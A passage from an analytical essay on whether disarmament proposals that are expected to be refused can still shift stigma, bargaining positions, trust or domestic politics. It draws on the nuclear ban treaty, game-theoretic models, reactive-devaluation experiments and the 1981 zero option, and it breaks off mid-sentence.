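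A simple prohibition avoided this problem. According to Kmentt, it was the one concrete step that states without nuclear weapons could take by themselves. They also had a precedent in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states negotiated in the 1960s to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. Argentina and Brazil had doubts about it and did not fully join until 1994, but the others went ahead.

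The campaigners did not expect the nuclear powers to follow soon. In 2013 Article 36 warned against expecting a ban to transform those states' policies immediately, and acknowledged that they would have no more direct legal duty to disarm than before. The following year it predicted that the nuclear powers would threaten friendly governments with repercussions in defence or trade. Kmentt likewise wrote that the treaty could not eliminate a single weapon while the nuclear powers stayed out, but he wrote this after they had refused, when it was convenient to have a modest aim. The earlier papers are better evidence that the campaigners foresaw the refusal and planned for it.

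Other governments wanted to wait. In October 2013 Australia spoke for seventeen states, most of them American allies, that wanted to discuss security along with humanitarian concerns. A few months later Julie Bishop, the Australian foreign minister, made the case in a newspaper article headlined "We Must Engage, Not Enrage Nuclear Countries". Germany argued in 2016 that nobody could realistically expect effective disarmament without engaging the states that had the weapons. At that year's UN working group, American allies backed parallel practical steps instead, such as bringing the treaty against nuclear tests into force, as Arms Control Today's *Group Seeks Nuclear Ban Negotiations* reported.

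Article 36 thought these governments were really trying to preserve the status of weapons they relied on. That was probably part of their motive, since most of them counted on American nuclear protection. But a government can rely on that protection and still sincerely doubt that a ban will bring disarmament.

In August 2016 the working group voted 68 to 22 to recommend negotiations (Tabirian, 2016, *State Dept.: U.N. Working Group's Push for Nuke Ban 'Unbalanced, Unrealistic'*). The General Assembly approved the negotiations in December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. About 40 states, including the five recognised nuclear powers, boycotted the talks. The others adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017.

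### Does the norm bind only those who had no weapons?

The obvious objection is that the ban restrains the wrong states, since most states without nuclear weapons had already renounced them under the NPT. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Responding to the "Ban"*, the US government's position was that no state with nuclear weapons would join, so the treaty "will not actually eliminate a single nuclear weapon".

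Kmentt finds this objection circular when it comes from states that have the weapons. They refuse to join because the treaty will not eliminate weapons, but their refusal is the reason it will not. He also argues that governments are more likely to give up a weapon once it is illegal and widely condemned, as the conventions on biological and chemical weapons suggest. The chemical weapons precedent is weaker than he implies, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had such weapons and had set up a joint working group on the convention. Its supporters were therefore not trying to create a norm over the opposition of states that had the weapons.

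Campaigners could also point to how strongly the United States opposed the ban. On 17 October 2016 it wrote to its NATO allies urging them to vote against negotiations, "not to merely abstain", and to stay away if talks began. In *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban*, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that led the public campaign, contrasted this letter with the American claim that a ban without the nuclear powers would be meaningless.

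Harries (2017) explained in *The Real Problem With a Nuclear Ban Treaty* how both American claims could be true. The ban might weaken the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons without bringing the world any closer to abolishing nuclear weapons. He thought stigma could influence governments only where activists can influence nuclear policy, so it would affect Britain and the NATO host countries but not Russia or China. He also thought Western restraint would not persuade Russia and China to disarm, because their greatest long-term worry was American conventional strength.

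Kmentt replied that the treaty is directed at the weapons, not at any country, and that open societies also argue harder about climate change and human rights. This is a fair defence of the campaigners' motives, but it does not answer Harries's main point that if only one side's public takes the norm seriously, its government may give something up while its rivals do not. The American letter is therefore good evidence that officials expected the ban to matter inside the alliance, but it is of little use in judging whether the ban could lead to general disarmament.

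### What the view predicts

If the stigma argument is right, governments, investors and the public in countries that stayed outside the treaty should change in ways that are hard to explain otherwise. More signatures from states that never wanted nuclear weapons would not show whether the argument is right.

| Area | What should change outside the treaty | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
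| Policy | Nuclear-armed governments cut or delay weapons programmes after critics use the ban against them | Tight budgets, or better relations between rivals |
| Finance | Banks in non-member countries drop the manufacturers and cite the ban | Ethical rules older than the ban, like Norway's |
| Alliances | Host countries ask for American weapons to leave, or decline to buy aircraft to carry them | Distrust of a particular American president |
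| Opinion | Support for the weapons falls, most of all among people who have heard of the ban | A war or an accident |

Timing would help to separate these explanations. A bank that sold its shares in 2018 and cited the treaty is better evidence of the treaty's influence than one that had been selling them since 2004. Location matters too. Changes only in NATO countries would support Harries's version of the argument, in which stigma works only on democracies. The campaigners' hope of elimination requires some change in Russia and China as well.

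It is harder to say how long to wait before judging whether the campaigners were right. Women's suffrage took 82 years to reach its tipping point, so a decade without disarmament would not refute the campaigners. But they expected some of the effects on investment and alliances well before disarmament, and if those effects did not appear, that would count against them much sooner.

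## Third view: the call moves the negotiating partner

A government that publicly rejects a proposal may still come to expect to concede more than it had planned, or decide that the proposer is less dangerous than it had feared. Either change could lead to a later agreement, even if the original proposal had no chance of being accepted.

### Asking for more than the other side will give

*Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities* (Iklé and Leites, 1961) uses an imaginary disarmament negotiation to explain how an unacceptable demand can help the side that makes it. Blue wants many inspections and Red wants few, which is their only disagreement. Blue would rather have no treaty than accept fewer inspections than its minimum, which is 12 or 13, though it is not sure which. It thinks the most Red would accept is between 18 and 21. As far as Blue can tell, the two sides might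 agree on any number from 12 to 21.

Blue may still ask for 23 inspections. Iklé and Leites called this a sham bargaining position, because Blue is pretending to think that Red might accept it. Blue may sincerely want that many inspections and be pretending only about what Red will accept.

Red does not know Blue's limit either, so it has to guess where the talks will end. Suppose Red has offered 11 inspections and expects the two sides to meet in the middle. If Blue opens with 19, Red will expect to settle at 15. If Blue opens with 23, Red will expect to settle at 17 and may base its next offer on that.

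The demand may also change what Red is willing to accept. Iklé and Leites compared this to a buyer telling a seller that he "knows" the seller can still profit at some low price. They thought that governments often began talks without knowing their own limits, and that changes in those limits were the essence of negotiation. Game theorists, by contrast, usually assumed that each side's preferences stayed fixed during a game.

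Blue can later drop from 23 to 22, which is a sham concession because Blue never expected to get 23. Dropping from 17 to 16 would be a genuine concession, because Blue would be giving up an inspection it thought Red would have accepted. Red may find it hard to tell the difference. Many negotiators believe that one concession deserves another, so Red may answer a sham concession with a genuine one.

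Admiral Turner Joy, who negotiated with the Communist side during the Korean War, wrote that Americans should not compromise with a man who insists that two plus two equals six. Iklé and Leites replied that political negotiators often do, because during the talks they learn to accept that it equals five.

### The evidence on opening demands

Iklé and Leites cited a bargaining experiment by Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker, in which a buyer and a seller exchanged bids. The seller made 14 bids that the buyer could not accept, while the buyer made only seven that the seller could not accept, and the seller won a much larger share of the gains. This one result cannot show that the unacceptable bids caused the seller's success, since a stubborn seller might have done well anyway.

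Psychologists have since studied anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates toward it. In laboratory negotiations over a price, a high opening demand often brings a better deal, although an extreme one can lead the other side to walk away. The participants are usually strangers, and there is usually a price that suits both. In arms talks, no deal suits both sides if one government prefers its weapons to any treaty on offer. If Evangelista is right that the talks of the mid-1950s were a Deadlock, no opening demand would have produced a treaty.

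### Why a defender of the status quo starts behind

An employer usually enters wage talks expecting to pay somewhat more, so it can open with a low offer and raise it without reaching its limit. A government that is content with the status quo opens with that as its position, but it is also the least the government will accept, so any concession has to be genuine. Iklé and Leites thought Western governments faced this problem when Khrushchev demanded a new status for West Berlin.

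The problem gets worse as the talks go on. People forget that the defender's first position was also its limit, so they treat it as an opening bid and expect the defender to move from it. Other countries conclude that a fair outcome lies about halfway between the two positions, although there may be no terms that both sides prefer to no agreement.

A call for abolition could put a nuclear-armed state in the same difficulty. If the state has 1,000 warheads and its critics demand zero, 500 may look like a reasonable compromise to everyone except the state. One defence is for the state to make large demands of its own. Henry Kissinger, later US secretary of state, rejected the idea that the West should avoid "unacceptable" proposals, partly because avoiding them would confine East–West debate to subjects that embarrassed the West.

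Sham positions have drawbacks, however. A government may struggle to win public support for them. The other side may conclude that there is no room for agreement, or that the proposer does not want one, and break off the talks. The Russia scholar Philip Mosely added that Soviet delegations would not report a Western position to Moscow as firm until they had attacked it from every side. An exaggerated demand might not survive those attacks. For talks with the Soviets, Iklé and Leites preferred a single position that was better for the West than its own limit but still within what they thought Moscow would accept. In their example, Blue would ask for perhaps 17 inspections and defend that number as if it were its limit.

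On this view, an expected refusal does little harm as long as the talks continue. The refusing party's later offers should move towards the demand, and the proposer should then settle for less than it demanded. If Red knows that Blue never expected to get 23, Red will learn little about Blue's limit from the demand, though the demand may still anchor Red's offers somewhat.

The proposer must also be free to accept less than it demanded. A foreign ministry can drop a demand for abolition in exchange for a limit on missiles, but a campaign that wants to make a weapon shameful would weaken its own case by agreeing to a smaller number of those weapons.

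### Osgood's small steps

A bargainer benefits from hiding what it would settle for, but not when the obstacle is mistrust. A rival that fears a trick will not sign even on terms it likes, so the proposer has to reassure the rival that it does not intend to exploit the rival's restraint.

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for doing this, which became known as GRIT, short for "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction". One country would begin with a conciliatory step. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each step should be small and reversible enough to leave the country safe, but clear enough to convince its adversary that something has changed. If the adversary responded with a comparable step, the first country would take a bigger one, a process Osgood called "an arms race in reverse".

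An article in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) sets out his rules. The steps should vary in kind and place, and might involve trade or science as well as weapons. The adversary should not be able to predict them. The country should announce each step publicly beforehand, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite some response. It should keep taking steps for a considerable time, even if the adversary doesn't respond at once.

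The last rule allows for refusal. A suspicious government will probably dismiss the first step as propaganda, so its silence does not yet mean that the policy has failed. Another of Osgood's rules limits the country's risk in the meantime by tying it to how much the adversary has reciprocated. Together, the rules suggest that a country should keep taking small steps after a refusal but hold back the larger ones.

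The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, distinguished such steps more sharply from calls on others. He held that an initiative is genuine only if the country taking it does not demand that its rival do the same. But he doubted the strategy would work, because he saw the Cold War as a conflict of national interests that goodwill could not resolve. He also expected resistance at home from workers whose jobs depended on making weapons.

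Supporters of GRIT point to the thaw of 1963, when President Kennedy halted atmospheric nuclear tests and the Soviet Union responded with steps of its own. It is uncertain whether Kennedy was following Osgood. According to the Belfer Center, he knew the book, and Sarah Bidgood, in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021), found it listed in his papers, in one case as a gift from a man in Michigan. But McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said much later that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech announcing the halt. The thaw may show that unilateral steps can work, but it hardly tested Osgood's full programme.

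### How much a call tells a suspicious rival

An untrustworthy government can take small, reversible steps as safely as a trustworthy one. Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a government may keep its word on small matters and break it when the stakes and the temptation are higher.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the proposer is trustworthy, meaning it would keep an agreement instead of exploiting it. The rival also has a view of how trustworthy and untrustworthy proposers behave.

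| What the rival sees | Trustworthy actors who would do this | Untrustworthy actors who would do this | Rival's new estimate that the proposer is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call for a ban | 90% | 80% | about 33% |
| A costly restraint | 60% | 10% | 72% |

The last column can be worked out from a hypothetical group of 100 proposers, of whom 30 are trustworthy and 70 are not. If 27 of the trustworthy proposers and 56 of the untrustworthy ones would make the call, a rival that hears it has about a 33% chance (27 out of 83) of dealing with a trustworthy proposer. Only 18 trustworthy and 7 untrustworthy proposers would accept the restraint, so the chance rises to 72% (18 out of 25) for a proposer that accepts it.

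Repeating the call adds almost nothing to the rival's trust, because a government that has made a speech once can easily make it again. Even if each repetition were new evidence, it would take about 15 calls to raise that trust as much as one act of restraint.

The example also shows that a call is weaker evidence of trustworthiness when refusal is expected. If there is a real chance that the rival will say yes, an untrustworthy proposer risks having to keep its word. Suppose that because of this risk only 40% of untrustworthy actors make the call, compared with 90% of trustworthy ones. Hearing the call would then raise the rival's estimate from 30% to 49%. If refusal is certain, untrustworthy actors do not face this risk, and 90% of them might make the call too. The rival's estimate would then stay at 30%.

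There may be an exception. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* uses a model to argue that a leader can sometimes reassure a foreign partner by announcing an intention to cooperate, if businesses then make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. A call for a weapons ban could have this effect if manufacturers immediately began converting their factories, but they are unlikely to do so if they expect the other side to refuse.

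### Kydd's costly reassurance

The example was based on the assumption that trustworthy actors are more willing to accept a restraint that puts them at a disadvantage. The political scientist Andrew Kydd based a theory on this difference in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Both kinds of government suffer if they show restraint and their rival exploits it. An untrustworthy government also gives up a chance to exploit its rival when it shows restraint. A trustworthy government does not want that chance, so it will take greater risks to achieve cooperation.

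In Kydd's model, two governments meet twice, and the second meeting matters more. If the stakes in the first are very low, an untrustworthy government will cooperate too, so that it can cheat later when there is more to gain. This is Wheeler's objection. If the first stakes are very high, even a trustworthy government will not take the risk. Only trustworthy governments cooperate within a range between these extremes, so the first meeting reveals which kind each one is. In a 2005 book, Kydd claimed that such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other at the start, though with less trust the first stakes must be lower.

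Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. A computer paired them at random and privately told each player whether to play as "benign" or "hostile". In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for cheating a cooperative partner, 33 cents if neither cooperated, and nothing for cooperating with a partner who cheated. A hostile player earned more from cheating a cooperative partner than from cooperating with one. The first round worked the same way, but with stakes ranging from a fifth of these amounts to double.

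With those payoffs, a benign player should cooperate in the second round only if the partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If *p* is that likelihood, cooperating earns *p* dollars on average and refusing earns (1 + *p*)/3, which are equal when *p* is one half. The rival in the earlier example would therefore still refuse after hearing a call, when its trust was 33%. After seeing costly restraint, when its trust was 72%, it would have reason to cooperate if it also expected a trustworthy proposer to cooperate.

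The results supported Kydd's reasoning but not his optimism. Benign players accounted for less than 60% of first-round cooperation at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so cooperation at higher stakes was better evidence of good intentions. Pairs of benign players did best when the first stakes were moderate, as the model predicts, but even then only a little over 40% of those pairs went on to cooperate in the second round.

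Initial trust mattered more than Kydd had claimed. When players began with a one-in-three chance of facing a benign partner, 60 to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate, even at moderate stakes. Under high trust, some players were too pessimistic and gave up money by not attempting cooperation.

Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that policymakers may reason more carefully than the students in their experiment. The students also could not talk to one another, so the experiment measured the effect of restraint but did not test whether a call adds to that effect.

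In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) studied three unilateral initiatives by the United States and the Soviet Union. They recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, whereas Osgood wanted steps that a country could safely undo. Being able to undo a step protects the country that takes it, but also gives a rival less evidence of good faith. Bidgood and Revill also advise governments to raise an initiative privately with the other side before announcing it, so that it looks less like propaganda. They caution that three cases cannot support firm general rules.

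If the theory of reassurance is right, a call that everyone expects to fail should hardly change a rival's opinion of the caller. Restraint should change that opinion more, especially if the caller keeps it up after the rival refuses to reciprocate, as governments have sometimes done with halts to nuclear testing. The rival may take years to respond, so a refusal in the first few months is weak evidence that the restraint has failed.

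### Committing one's own side

Blue and Red have so far behaved like two individuals, but Iklé and Leites noted that a government is made up of people and groups whose interests partly conflict. They also observed that a leader who publicly stakes his prestige on certain terms may convince an opponent that he cannot settle for less. The same commitment can put pressure on the leader's own officials.

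A president may want deep cuts in nuclear weapons that his defence ministry does not want. If he argues for them in private, the ministry can delay or ask for further studies. Once he has publicly called for abolition, officials who object to a smaller cut have to explain why they oppose a step towards their government's declared goal. Mikhail Gorbachev's 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons by the end of the century may be an example, since it publicly committed the Soviet military to an aim that many officers had reason to dislike.

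Officials may let such a call go ahead because they expect the other side to refuse. A ministry that would oppose a serious offer may see no point in opposing a speech, and may even help write it. If the rival then accepts part of the proposal, the ministry will end up defending a position it agreed to only because it expected a refusal.

Something similar happened during the thaw of 1963. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly, wrote that the Soviet Union answered American gestures and then added some of its own. Washington was "put on the spot" because it had to respond or damage the new mood, but responding risked losing control of the process. By autumn the exchange had begun to stall, so the pressure to continue did not last.

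Governments can also escape commitments of this kind, as the United States did when it abandoned its own troop ceilings in 1956. The conditions attached to the ceilings allowed it to do so, which suggests that a detailed, unconditional proposal binds officials more firmly than a vague one.

A call may also help dissenters in the other government. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, foreign governments pressed West Germany to stimulate its economy, and German officials who already favoured a stimulus used that pressure to get it adopted. A disarmament proposal could similarly strengthen a minority who support it within a government that rejects it, provided such a minority exists and can be seen agreeing with a rival without too much political damage.

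A commitment of this kind may have no visible effect while the rival keeps refusing, since nobody has to act on it. If the call has bound the proposer's officials, records from the period when the rival moves closer to accepting should show opponents of the goal arguing over terms and timing, because they can no longer easily reject the goal itself.

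## Fourth view: the call changes nothing or does harm

Sceptics doubt that a refused call will change the mind of anyone whose opinion matters. Many think governments arm because of political conflicts, which a proposal leaves untouched. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, lists two beliefs about arms control among the fallacies of US policy: that negotiations improve political relations by themselves, and that a rival will stop building weapons if the United States does. These sceptics consider a call merely useless, but other critics think it can make matters worse.

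### Why a rival should discount free statements

How much a listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how far the speaker and listener want the same thing. The economist Thomas Schelling noted this in 1960, and the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) describe the two extremes. If both parties want the same outcome, the speaker can tell the whole truth and the listener can believe it. If one party's gain is always the other's loss, the listener should ignore everything the speaker says.

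In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled the cases between these extremes, where a speaker knows something the listener needs to know but wants the listener to act on it somewhat differently than the listener would choose to. They found that the speaker can reveal the truth only roughly.

Suppose a government has learned how dangerous a new weapon is, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its rival thinks every value equally likely and wants to limit its own programme to match the danger, so a danger of 40 would call for a limit of 40. The government wants the rival to go 10 points further. It cannot simply report the number, because if it found 40 it would be tempted to say 50. A rival that expected this would subtract 10, which would tempt the government to say 60.

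A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the government says "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The rival will then set a limit of 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A government that found exactly 30 would like a limit of 40, which is equally far from both. One that found less prefers 15, and one that found more prefers 65, so none of them gains by misreporting. If the government wanted the rival to go 25 points further instead of 10, even this rough report would not be credible, and the rival would learn nothing.

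A government that calls for a ban would often benefit from its rival's restraint no matter how dangerous the weapon is. The rival therefore has good reason to treat its warnings about the weapon as self-interested.

Trager's finding about negotiations over two issues is an exception. In the numerical example, a state may threaten war over one or both of two issues. There is a 60% chance that it is serious about each, and so a 36% chance that it is serious about both. A state that is serious about only one issue has a reason to say so, since the other side will then concede that issue. The states that claim to be serious about both are therefore the 36% that are and the 16% that are bluffing about both. On hearing the claim, the other side can raise its estimate of the chance that the state is serious about both from 36% to 69% (36 out of 52). If the state names only one issue, the other side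 can be certain that the state is serious about that issue.

By analogy, a government that asked its rival to give up one type of missile and openly accepted the rest might be more believable than one that demanded the end of all weapons. But the analogy holds only if the government really would accept the other weapons if its rival gave up that missile, and a government that expects a refusal never has to show that it would.

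Having several speakers can also help. Trager cites the economist Marco Battaglini, who showed that a listener can sometimes learn the full truth when several issues are at stake and more than one expert gives an opinion. A joint warning from scientists in rival countries might therefore be more informative than one from either government, if the scientists' biases differ.

Some calls also put the caller at more risk than they seem to. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, as one end of a range. At the other end, people can withhold information but cannot lie. Speaking up can also be risky for people who are telling the truth. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) conducted more than 50 interviews about China with American foreign-policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. They found a variety of opinions, but many participants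 described "hawkflation" or "groupthink", and about a quarter of those surveyed had noticed professional pressure. An official who called for restraint in that climate might be risking their career. Beijing would learn something from the call only if it knew about the pressure and thought that an insincere official would have given in to it.

A historian could test the cheap talk argument by comparing a rival's private assessments of the caller before and after the call. If the assessments changed only when the caller gave something up, the critics would be right about the caller's intentions.

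They could still be wrong that the call changed nothing, because the listener may find some of the proposal's ideas useful. John Tirman, who helped fund the American peace movement, conceded in an interview (Russian Peace and Democracy, *John Tirman (unilateral initiatives)*, 1994) that the movement had no great success at home. But he believed Soviet negotiators had adopted many ideas from Western peace researchers, especially in the talks that led to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Tirman had an interest in believing this, and he admitted he had not researched it thoroughly.

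### The same plan under different names

A rival may also dislike a proposal because of who made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the best-known experiment, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in San Francisco about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately, then keep cutting until none were left early in the next century. The researchers told some people that the plan came from President Reagan, others that it came from Mikhail Gorbachev, and the rest that it came from unnamed analysts.

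Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, reports how people judged identical terms attributed to different sources. Of those who thought the plan was Reagan's, 90% considered it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80% of those who thought it came from analysts and 44% of those who thought it was Gorbachev's. Attributing the plan to a rival leader instead of Reagan roughly halved that share.

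That reaction may have been rational, because people who know little about missiles have reason to suspect that a Soviet leader would propose only what suited the Soviet Union. The plan really was Gorbachev's, and a pedestrian who suspected a catch in his actual offer would have been right. It had a condition that Ross's summary of the survey does not mention. According to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range weapons if the United States halted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to build defences against missiles.

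Another of Ross's studies is harder to explain by such suspicion. In it, Stanford students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa, and they thought less of whichever compromise the university was supposedly about to adopt. The offer itself seems to have made a concession less attractive.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same effect with actual peace plans in a live conflict. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli plan lower when they thought Palestinians had written it. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. When the researchers attributed a proposal to a dovish Israeli government, Arabs and Jewish hawks both thought it was bad for their own people, but Jewish doves did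 not.

Divisions within a country can have a similar effect. In survey experiments on Colombia's peace agreement, Garbiras-Díaz, García-Sánchez and Matanock found that people supported or opposed its provisions depending on whether they felt close to the politicians who backed them. Extra information about the provisions made little difference.

These experiments suggest that a government that wants its rival's public to like a plan should let a neutral party propose it. They are weaker evidence on whether governments refuse plans for this reason, since officials can study the terms at length and have advisers who understand them. Reactive devaluation could explain the American retreat from its own troop ceilings in 1956, but Evangelista's explanation fits equally well: Washington did not want a treaty. Better evidence would come from asking officials to rate real proposals without telling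 them the source, or from finding terms that a government refused from a rival and then accepted from a neutral state.

Reactive devaluation can also help the proposer with its own public. Maoz (2006), in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, gave Israeli Jews a news report about an Israeli offer. Those who read that the Palestinians had rejected the offer rated it more highly than those who read that they had accepted it. Perhaps they reasoned that an offer the other side disliked could not have given much away. Only doves reacted this way, so the refusal did not win over the hawks. Because Maoz compared rejection with acceptance, it is also unclear whether rejection made the offer more attractive or acceptance made it less so.

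### Teaching a rival not to listen

If a government keeps making offers its rival won't accept, the rival may stop studying them. Trager recounts a similar argument about threats by the political scientist Anne Sartori. In 1968 President Johnson distinguished between American interests in Berlin, which he was committed to defending, and those in Czechoslovakia, which he was not. If he had threatened the Soviet Union over Czechoslovakia without meaning it, Moscow might have decided he was a bluffer and doubted his word on Berlin too.

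This could happen with proposals. Suppose a foreign ministry judges a rival's next offer by the rival's past offers, and at first thinks an offer is as likely to be sincere as not. After *n* insincere offers, by a common statistical rule, the chance that the next one is sincere is 1/(*n* + 2). That is one in three after the first offer and one in ten after the eighth. If studying an offer properly takes effort worth a tenth of what a sincere offer would bring, the ministry will stop studying them after the ninth insincere offer, when the chance falls to one in eleven. If the tenth is sincere, the ministry will miss it and may never discover its mistake.

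The argument about lost credibility is hard to combine with the one about cheap talk. If a rival already ignores a government's cheap talk, the government has no credibility to lose. Critics who use both arguments have to assume that the rival listened at first.

For a refusal to damage a proposer's reputation, the rival must also believe that the proposer wanted to be refused, or at least did not care. A campaign that sincerely asks for the same ban every year gives its opponents no reason to think it is bluffing. A new leader may get a fresh hearing, since a reputation for bluffing may belong more to a person than to a state.

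The 1980s offer some evidence against the critics. Gorbachev's abolition plan of January 1986 came after decades of Soviet calls for total disarmament, so American officials could easily have dismissed it. Instead, they debated it for more than a month, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents. The earlier calls may still have made them cautious, since Reagan's reply dealt only with the first part of the plan.

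The critics' case would be stronger if archives showed that officials had dismissed an offer because of earlier ones, without examining its terms. An experimenter could also tell one of two groups about a series of unacceptable offers from a government, then show both groups the same acceptable offer from that government. If the group that knew about the earlier offers was less willing to negotiate, those offers would be the cause.

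### What happens to smaller measures

Diplomats and campaigners have limited time and money. If they spend them on abolition, they may neglect a test ban or a crisis hotline that governments would accept. Cameron and Gibson had the same worry about doomed bills in Congress. A demand for abolition may also lead campaigners to see smaller measures they would once have welcomed as a betrayal, and to oppose them.

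Conversely, a politician who would have called a modest limit radical may support it once crowds demand abolition. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. It resembles anchoring, except that the people who make the high demand need not be the ones who settle for less.

A possible example is the American nuclear freeze campaign, which asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner recounts in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that the Reagan administration lobbied hard against freeze resolutions in Congress and said that a freeze would badly damage national security, but also adapted its arms control policy to the antinuclear mood. One critic complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration", which Wittner thinks was an exaggeration. The campaign did not get its freeze, but it may have helped prompt proposals that the administration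 would not otherwise have made.

Those who want abolition may worry that a small success like this will satisfy the public and weaken pressure for anything larger. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, also worried about false comfort. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of his biography, he thought the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, might have seemed to slow the arms race while the Soviet Union kept building. He opposed interim agreements and moratoria because he believed they had tended to benefit Moscow.

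The public may be easy to satisfy. In a survey by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 84 to 88% of Americans supported arms control talks with Russia and China, but most knew little about particular agreements. Supporters who do not know what a treaty contains may struggle to tell a substantial limit from a token one.

Budgets and calendars would help decide between the two possibilities. It would be displacement if a foundation moved its grants from a test ban to abolition and no other donor replaced them, but not if money and attention for both grew together. Legislators who opposed a modest limit before the call and then backed it as an alternative to abolition would be evidence for the radical flank effect. The limit passing after the call would not be enough, since relations with the rival might have improved in the meantime.

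### An argument for racing ahead

Proposing a halt so that a foreign rival will be embarrassed by refusing can weaken supporters of restraint at home. Before the proposal, they can argue that the rival might agree if asked. Once the rival publicly refuses, they lose that argument, and their opponents can quote the refusal. A legislator who was undecided about a new weapon may then vote to fund it because the other side has said it will not stop.

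The people who make the call can become targets too. Wittner notes that in November 1982 Reagan said "Soviet agents" had instigated the freeze movement. Voters who believe such a charge may become suspicious of the next proposal for restraint, including one from their own government.

A call may also cause a backlash in the rival's country. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) describes survey experiments in China in which American trade barriers made people less supportive of trade, and parallel experiments had the same result for cooperation on technology. Some respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular. But the reaction to a call is likely to be weaker, because a trade barrier harms people and a call is only a request.

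Calls from the side that is ahead are especially likely to cause resentment. If one country has 100 advanced missiles and its rival has 60, a freeze stops the rival from closing the gap, so the rival may suspect the leader's motives. American calls to slow AI have met similar suspicion in China. The leader may be sincere, and may even be giving up a chance to widen its lead, but the country behind cannot easily know this.

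The history of arms control gives such suspicions some support. In *Negotiating Primacy*, the historian James Cameron (2025) argues that the United States used the idea of "strategic stability" to tip the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union in the talks that produced the START I treaty of 1991. Both superpowers said they wanted stability, but they disagreed about which weapons threatened it, and the treaty followed the American definition. He says the United States continued an approach from the 1970s, trying to limit Soviet advantages in numbers while leaving its own strengths in high technology alone. A leading state could answer the suspicion by offering to limit the weapons in which it is ahead, but it would then give up more than a call requires.

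The best reply to the backlash argument is that people who cite a refusal as a reason to build usually wanted to build already. Even without a refusal, they could have said that the rival would never agree. Hostility towards the rival may also be so widespread that a refusal adds little to it. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* observes that Democrats and Republicans have gradually come to agree that China is a threat. The high support for talks in the survey by Smetana and colleagues suggests that earlier failures have not turned Americans against negotiation, although someone can favour both talks and a larger arsenal.

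A direct test would need three groups of voters. The first would read nothing about a proposal, the second would read that their government had proposed a halt and was waiting for an answer, and the third would read that the rival had refused. If the third group was the most willing to pay for new weapons, the refusal would have caused a backlash. If the second and third groups were equally willing, and more willing than the first, the call itself would have caused the increase.

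## Can a proposal expected to fail lead to a treaty? The offers of 1981 and 1986

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each made the other a sweeping nuclear proposal that some of its own officials expected to fail. The American proposal, the "zero option" of 1981, became a treaty six years later. Mikhail Gorbachev's plan of January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons never became a treaty, but it helped revive the talks that led to the American proposal's success. Historians can now read many of the internal papers on both proposals, and participants' recollections.

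### The zero option

The dispute began with the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that carried three warheads and could reach almost any target in Western Europe. NATO had no comparable land-based missile. In December 1979 the allies decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, and to seek a treaty limiting such weapons in the meantime. Of the American missiles, 108 would be fast, very accurate Pershing IIs and the rest slower cruise missiles.

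President Reagan took office in 1981 with little interest in a treaty, but West European governments faced growing protests and pressed him to open talks, which he agreed to do in May. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, then suggested that the United States offer to cancel its planned missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of that range, in Asia as well as Europe.

Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, objected that this was "not negotiable", according to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. He feared people would conclude that the United States was negotiating only as a cover for building more weapons. Perle was in no hurry for an agreement, so he did not see this as a drawback. But he recalled that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, "was afraid that the Soviets would accept it", in which case the United States would have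 had to give up its new missiles.

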